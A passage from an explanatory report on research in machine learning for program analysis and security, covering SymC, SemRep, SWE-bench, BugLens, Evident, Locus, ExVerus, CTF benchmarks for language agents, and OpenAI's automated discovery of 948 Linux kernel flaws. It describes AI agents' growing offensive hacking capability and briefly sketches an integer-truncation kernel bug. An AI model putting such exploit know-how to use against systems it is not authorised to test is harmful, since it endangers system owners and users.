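3: z = x + y
```

Lines 1 and 2 don't use each other's results, so a programmer can swap them and z will still be 11. Line 3 has to stay last because it uses both x and y, so only two of the six possible orders are safe.

A program dependence graph uses arrows to show which lines depend on others. In the example, one arrow runs from line 1 to line 3 and another from line 2 to line 3. Swapping lines 1 and 2 turns each arrow into the other, so the graph is unchanged, but swapping lines 1 and 3 would reverse an arrow.

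The new network, SymC, is a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. A transformer represents each instruction as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it with information from the other instructions. In SymC, the weight that instruction i gives to instruction j depends on a sum:

score(i, j) + d(i, j)

The score depends on what the two instructions contain, and d depends on where they are in the dependence graph. The network needs d to tell safe orders from unsafe ones, because without it the network would ignore order completely and treat an unsafe order as the same program. Swapping lines 1 and 2 leaves d unchanged, so each line keeps its own numbers when it moves.

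SymC can then make one prediction for the whole program by averaging the network's outputs for the lines. In a simplified example, the network reduces lines 1, 2 and 3 to the single numbers 2, 4 and 9. After the swap the order is 4, 2, 9, but the average is still 5, so the prediction must be the same whatever the network learned in training.

Pei and colleagues tested the idea by asking models to predict a function's name before and after safe reorderings of its code. SymC never changed its answer. GPT-4 changed its answer in 43% of cases and CodeLlama in 18%. The nine other models averaged 31.4%, and the most stable of them changed its answer in 7% of cases. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the figures only show how common the problem was in 2023. SymC also beat extensively pretrained models by up to 67.5% across five analysis tasks, without such pretraining itself.

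A consistent answer can still be wrong, since a network that labeled every function "sort" would also be consistent. The guarantee covers only reordering, so it would not have prevented the error on Pei's poster, where renaming a list changed a model's answer from "sort" to "contains". In tests, SymC outperformed other models by up to 30.8% on changes beyond reordering, but it has no guarantee for those changes.

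The guarantee also depends on the graph. Finding exactly which instructions affect each other would mean following every possible run of a program, so SymC uses a cautious approximation that may include unnecessary arrows. A network that respects the symmetries of this larger graph does not always respect those of the exact one, though Pei and colleagues argue that it must. If the larger graph had an unnecessary arrow from line 1 to line 2 in the example, swapping them would no longer be a symmetry of that graph, and the guarantee would not cover this harmless change.

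### SemRep: writing equivalent programs

By 2026, Pei's group was taking a different approach, having the model represent a program's meaning as more source code. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *SemRep*, with Pei as last author, because building structures such as dependence graphs can take substantial resources. They also doubt that these structures suit language models, which learn mostly from source code.

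Before editing a program, the model writes a different version that should do the same thing. In one example, the model had to speed up graphics processor code that computes a mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. It first wrote the calculation out explicitly, then found a faster version that goes through the data once instead of in several passes.

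Li and colleagues train the model in two stages by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many answers and receives a reward for good ones. In the first stage the reward is:

reward = α × (the new program compiles) + β × (it gives the same outputs as the original on a set of tests)

Each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and α and β set their importance. The second stage adds a third term for carrying out the requested edit.

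To check that the gain didn't come simply from more training, Li and colleagues gave the same model, QwQ-32B, an equal amount of training on editing alone. On EditBench, a set of real editing tasks, this editing-only version solved 53.7% and SemRep solved 57.4%. SemRep matched OpenAI's o4-mini but trailed Claude Sonnet 4, also from 2025, which solved 66.7%. SemRep's lead over the editing-only version was larger on KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors. With 16 attempts per task, SemRep scored 93 for correctness and the editing-only version scored 74. When the editing-only version used SemRep's search method without its training, its score fell to 59, so the search method alone did not produce the gain.

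SemRep can handle many more kinds of change than SymC, including new loops and different library calls, but it relies on tests, whereas SymC has a proof. SemRep also runs code when someone uses the model, because it chooses between candidate programs by testing them. Trex avoided this so it could search millions of functions, but running code is easier to accept when the task is to improve a single program.

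## Measuring and using language models in software security

SemRep and Pei's other main projects at Chicago build on general-purpose language models. Pei had earlier co-written two papers, led by researchers at Princeton University, that tested such models, one on hacking exercises and the other on fixing real bugs.

### A hacking contest for language models

Capture the flag (CTF) is a security contest in which players break into a practice system to recover a hidden string, the flag. In *Language Agents as Hackers*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) used CTF to test language agents, which are language models that can run commands and read the results. The agent receives one or more files and an instruction in plain English, then uses a terminal to look for the flag. Grading is easy because the string is either right or wrong.

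The agents had "rudimentary cybersecurity knowledge" but couldn't complete multi-step tasks without extra help. The paper won the best paper award at a workshop on multi-agent security at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine learning conference.

That finding no longer describes the strongest models. In November 2026, Kovacs reported in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that OpenAI's agents had built working attacks on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. CTF tests have also become more demanding. DeepRed, the benchmark in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), puts agents in realistic, isolated virtual machines. It also gives partial credit, whereas pass-or-fail grading would score an agent that completes four of five steps the same as one that completes none.

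### SWE-bench

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from real software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Users there report bugs or request features as "issues", and developers propose code changes as "pull requests".

SWE-bench tests whether a language model can resolve issues reported in software projects. Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and a developer submits a pull request that fixes the crash and adds a test for that date. The new test fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, so it can also be used to check a model's fix. SWE-bench gives the model the issue and the old code, but not the developer's fix or the new test. It then applies the model's patch and runs the new test along with others that check the rest of the program. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

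Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and included at least one test that went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The average project had 438,000 lines of code, while the average fix changed about 33.

Claude 2 did best in the original comparison, solving 1.96% of the tasks. A simple keyword search chose which files each model saw, and at one common limit on input length, it missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. Better search would not have helped much, because Claude 2 solved only 4.8% when the researchers supplied the files that the real fix had changed, and 5.9% when they cut those files down to the code around the changes.

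The paper was an oral presentation at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a distinction given to about 1.2% of submissions. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), some of the benchmark's issues were too vague and some of its tests were too specific. In the calendar example, a test might reject a good fix because it requires an error message with exact wording that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024.

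In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value too, as the research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could come partly from memory. Many of the tests OpenAI audited still rejected correct solutions, so a model could fail a problem it had solved. Jimenez and colleagues had foreseen that models might see the problems in training, and designed their collection process so that others could keep adding newer issues.

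### Filtering warnings about the Linux kernel

Pei's projects at Chicago use language models as one part of a larger security tool. The first project deals with false alarms from static analysis, which are common for the kernel because it is too large to analyse very precisely. Suture, a tool that tracks untrusted data through kernel drivers, produced 251 warnings on an Android phone's kernel, and about 90% were false.

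*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) presents BugLens, a system that uses a language model to sort such warnings. BugLens first determines what would happen if an attacker could set the suspicious value to anything, ignoring any checks in the code. If the result would be harmless, BugLens drops the warning. Otherwise the model traces the value back through the program, looks up functions as it needs them, and works out what each check does and when it applies.

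That second stage is hard because a check can look effective without being so. Here is a simplified example:

```
if strict_mode and n > 16:
    n = 16
```

A check may not cover every path through a program. For example, code might limit `n` to 16 only when `strict_mode` is on. Li, Pei and colleagues found that models tended to classify code as safe if it contained a check, so they wrote instructions and worked examples that make the model list the paths that bypass a check as well as those that go through it.

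| Static tool | Warnings | Real bugs | False alarms left by BugLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suture | 251 | 24 | 9 |
| A tool built on CodeQL | 24 | 1 | 2 |

BugLens kept every real bug in both sets and cost about $0.10 per warning. It raised the share of Suture's warnings that were real from 10% to 72%. Suture's developers had dismissed four of the 24 real bugs when they reviewed the warnings by hand.

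The instructions made a large difference. Of the 22 real bugs among 120 warnings about the kernel's sound drivers, OpenAI's o3-mini missed 18 with a simple prompt, 10 with the stages but not the detailed guidance, and none with the full system. Other models did worse, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet still missing 13 with the full system. The perfect result for o3-mini may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the researchers wrote the guidance after studying the model's mistakes and took a majority vote over several runs, which hid some remaining errors.

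BugLens uses the static tool to search for suspicious code, which can cover far more code than a model could read carefully. The model then decides which warnings to drop, and nothing checks that decision. Three of Pei's co-authors revisited this design, without Pei, in a follow-up, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They point out that one bad run is enough to confirm a bug, but dismissing a warning means ruling out every possible bad run.

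One example is a real bug that both BugLens-style filtering and human reviewers had missed. The code rejects any number above 16, but an attacker can supply −4,294,967,279, which passes the check. The program then copies the number into a smaller, 32-bit variable, where it becomes 17, and a loop writes past the end of a 16-entry array.

In their system, Evident, the model writes a small program that sets up the relevant kernel code, and a conventional analyser examines the program. Evident drops a warning only if the analyser shows that no input can cause the error in that program. The table gives results with GPT-5.5 on 200 warnings.

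| System | False alarms dropped (of 160) | Real bugs dropped (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Codex, a coding agent | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |
| Evident | 102 | 0 |

For this test, the researchers switched off BugLens's first stage and counted any error that could occur as a bug, even a harmless one, so the result doesn't directly contradict the earlier perfect one. But GPT-5.5 is much newer than o3-mini, and it still dropped more than a quarter of the real bugs with BugLens and with both versions of Codex. When the researchers showed it Evident's small programs and the analyser's results and let it decide, it still dropped four of the 40. The analyser will also miss a bug if the model's small program leaves out the path that triggers it. Evident checks for common mistakes of this kind but can't rule them all out.

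### Locus: signposts for a fuzzer

A fuzzer can confirm a suspected bug by finding an input that triggers it. Directed fuzzing targets one particular bug, and the difficulty is telling whether an input is getting closer to triggering it. *Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write intermediate conditions that any successful input must meet. The fuzzer can abandon an input as soon as it fails one of them.

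One example in the Locus paper is an old bug in libpng, a library that reads PNG images. The bug occurs only if the file contains an oversized palette, or table of colours. The library reads the sections of a file in a loop, and existing fuzzers treat every kind of section as equally far from the bug. Locus's agent searches the code and proposes the condition "the file has a palette". It first puts the condition just before the faulty function, where it's almost useless because the program already makes a similar check there. The agent then moves it to the point where the library starts reading image data, since a palette must come before that data. This reduced the average time the fuzzer AFLGo needed to trigger the bug from about 20 hours to about 2.5.

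A wrong condition could make the fuzzer throw away the very input it needs. Locus therefore passes each one to a compiler, to make sure the program still builds, and then to a symbolic execution tool. Symbolic execution follows a program's paths using symbols in place of particular values, and solves for inputs that would take each path. Here it looks for a run in which:

condition is false, and the target bug still occurs

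If it finds one, Locus rejects the condition and the agent tries again.

This check made a large difference for the libpng bug. The fuzzer AFL++ took about 15 hours to trigger the bug by itself and 11 with the full system. With unchecked conditions, it failed to trigger the bug within the 24-hour limit.

Zhu and colleagues tested Locus with eight fuzzers on known bugs in widely used software and report an average speedup of 41.6 times. A few speedups of hundreds of times account for much of that average, and Locus usually makes a fuzzer two or three times faster. SelectFuzz has the highest average speedup, 214.2 times, but the median of its 21 measured speedups is only 2.9. For AFL++, the average is 15.3 and the median is about 2.1. Writing the conditions for one bug cost about $0.72 in model fees.

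The team also ran 42 searches, each lasting a day, on software that others had already fuzzed heavily, including the VLC media player. The paper's results list seven new bugs, though its abstract gives eight. Without Locus, AFL++ found two of the seven and SelectFuzz found three.

In this design, the model suggests where to look, symbolic execution screens the suggestions, and the fuzzer, as in NEUZZ, confirms any bug by running the real program. The screening is incomplete because a program with loops can have more paths than any tool can follow, so a bad condition may still pass and hide a bug.

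### ExVerus: repairing proofs with counterexamples

Unlike fuzzing, which finds bugs, a formal proof can rule them out. The tool Verus checks such proofs for programs written in Rust. The programmer states what the code should do and adds invariants, and Verus uses the automatic solver Z3 to check the proof. Writing the invariants is the hard part, and when a proof fails, the error message often does little to explain why.

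Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExVerus*, give the language model a counterexample, a set of concrete values for which the proof breaks down. This loop, based on one in the paper, adds the numbers from 1 to n:

```
i = 0
sum = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    sum = sum + i
```

The programmer wants to prove that `sum` ends up equal to n(n + 1)/2. Suppose the only invariant is that `sum` equals i(i + 1)/2. This is true on every pass, but the proof fails because of the counterexample n = 2, i = 3 and `sum` = 6. These values satisfy the invariant, and the loop has ended because 3 is not less than 2, but `sum` should be 3. The real program never reaches this state because it stops when i reaches 2. The invariant is correct but too weak, and adding `i <= n` rules out the counterexample and completes the proof. If the program could reach this state, the invariant would be wrong and would need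 replacing.

Verus can't easily supply counterexamples. In one case it turned a short proof into a 7,083-line query, and Z3 returned "unknown". ExVerus has the language model write a much smaller query about the program's own variables, for instance by assuming that a list has only two items. Z3 solves this smaller query, and the model uses the answers to propose repairs. If the fault is in an invariant, ExVerus also has Verus check that the counterexample is genuine.

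The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Simple retry" means showing the model the error message and asking it to try again. AutoVerus is an earlier system with hand-written repair advice.

| Benchmark | ExVerus | Simple retry | AutoVerus |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench (146 tasks) | 88.4 | 83.6 | 75.3 |
| DafnyBench (67) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| LCBench (28) | 28.6 | 25.0 | 14.3 |
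| HumanEval (68) | 41.2 | 29.4 | 27.9 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise ExVerus's lead over AutoVerus, but AutoVerus is at a disadvantage because its developers built it for an older version of Verus. Simple retry is the fairer comparison. ExVerus solved eight more tasks than simple retry on HumanEval, seven more on VerusBench and one more on LCBench. The advertised cost of $0.04 per task is for the cheap model DeepSeek-V3.1. The cost with GPT-4o was $0.42.

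ExVerus relies on Verus for the final check. If the model produces a false counterexample or a useless repair, it only wastes time, because Verus accepts nothing it can't prove. But Verus doesn't check whether the stated goal matches what the programmer wanted. If the goal for the loop above were only that `sum` is not negative, Verus would accept a program that always returned 0.

### OpenAI's 948 kernel flaws

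On 4 November 2026 OpenAI announced the results of a much larger search of the Linux kernel. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, one run validated 948 vulnerabilities and generated patches for them, for $1.2 million in model fees. Each flaw let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. Kovacs reports that the run cost roughly $1,280 per flaw, and that the agents used an unreleased OpenAI model and built a working attack for each one.

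The pipeline starts with "scout" and "analyst" agents, which look for flaws. Later stages validate the findings, assess whether an attacker could exploit them, and write patches. BugLens starts from a static tool's warnings and looks only for the kinds of bug that tool can detect. It is far cheaper, at about $25 for all 251 Suture warnings, but that price doesn't include a working attack or a patch. A person also still has to examine the remaining warnings.

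OpenAI's run was part of a wider increase in vulnerability discovery. TechSpot reported in September 2026 that the number of catalogued vulnerabilities per kernel release had risen from an average of about 500 to more than 1,500, and that AI tools had found most of the recent ones.

None of these sources covers the implications for hybrid methods like Pei's, so what follows is inference. The 948 flaws weaken one argument for these methods, that a language model needs a conventional tool to direct its search. OpenAI's agents may well use such tools, but strong models can evidently do much more of the search than they do in BugLens. If that trend continues, hand-designed guidance for finding bugs will probably become less useful as models improve.

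The argument for independent checks looks stronger. A working attack is itself a check because it shows that the flaw is real, however the model found it. No similar demonstration exists for safe code. Finding 948 flaws in the kernel doesn't show that no others remain, and the results with GPT-5.5 suggest that newer models still can't be trusted to dismiss a warning unaided. Sound analysis and proofs can rule out errors within stated limits, so conventional tools seem most likely to remain necessary for that task.

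### Pei's stated aims

Pei's aim is "safe machine learning for safe software". In a 2025 interview with the University of Chicago, Pei called machine learning and program analysis complementary and said that a model's predictions about code "should be interpretable and have formal guarantees".

The Chicago projects meet that standard to different degrees. ExVerus comes closest, since every proof it delivers has passed a formal check and a programmer can read the counterexamples behind it. Locus produces conditions a person can read, but its check is incomplete. BugLens explains its decisions in words but offers no guarantee. Li, Pei and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding symbolic verification, which is close to what Evident later did.

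Pei's main example in the interview was a tool for matching binary code, trained on execution traces. Pei said it beat earlier approaches "by orders of magnitude in both accuracy and efficiency". The tool's description fits Trex, but Trex's published gains over SAFE were much smaller than that.

In the interview and the research summary on Pei's web page, Pei takes no position on AI regulation or on how dangerous AI hacking could become. Two of the co-authored papers do mention risks. *Language Agents as Hackers* gives possible misuse as a reason to measure what agents can do. The ExVerus paper warns that people may trust a passing proof too much, and recommends human review when the stakes are high. The papers have five and eight authors respectively, and their statements about particular research don't establish Pei's own views on policy.
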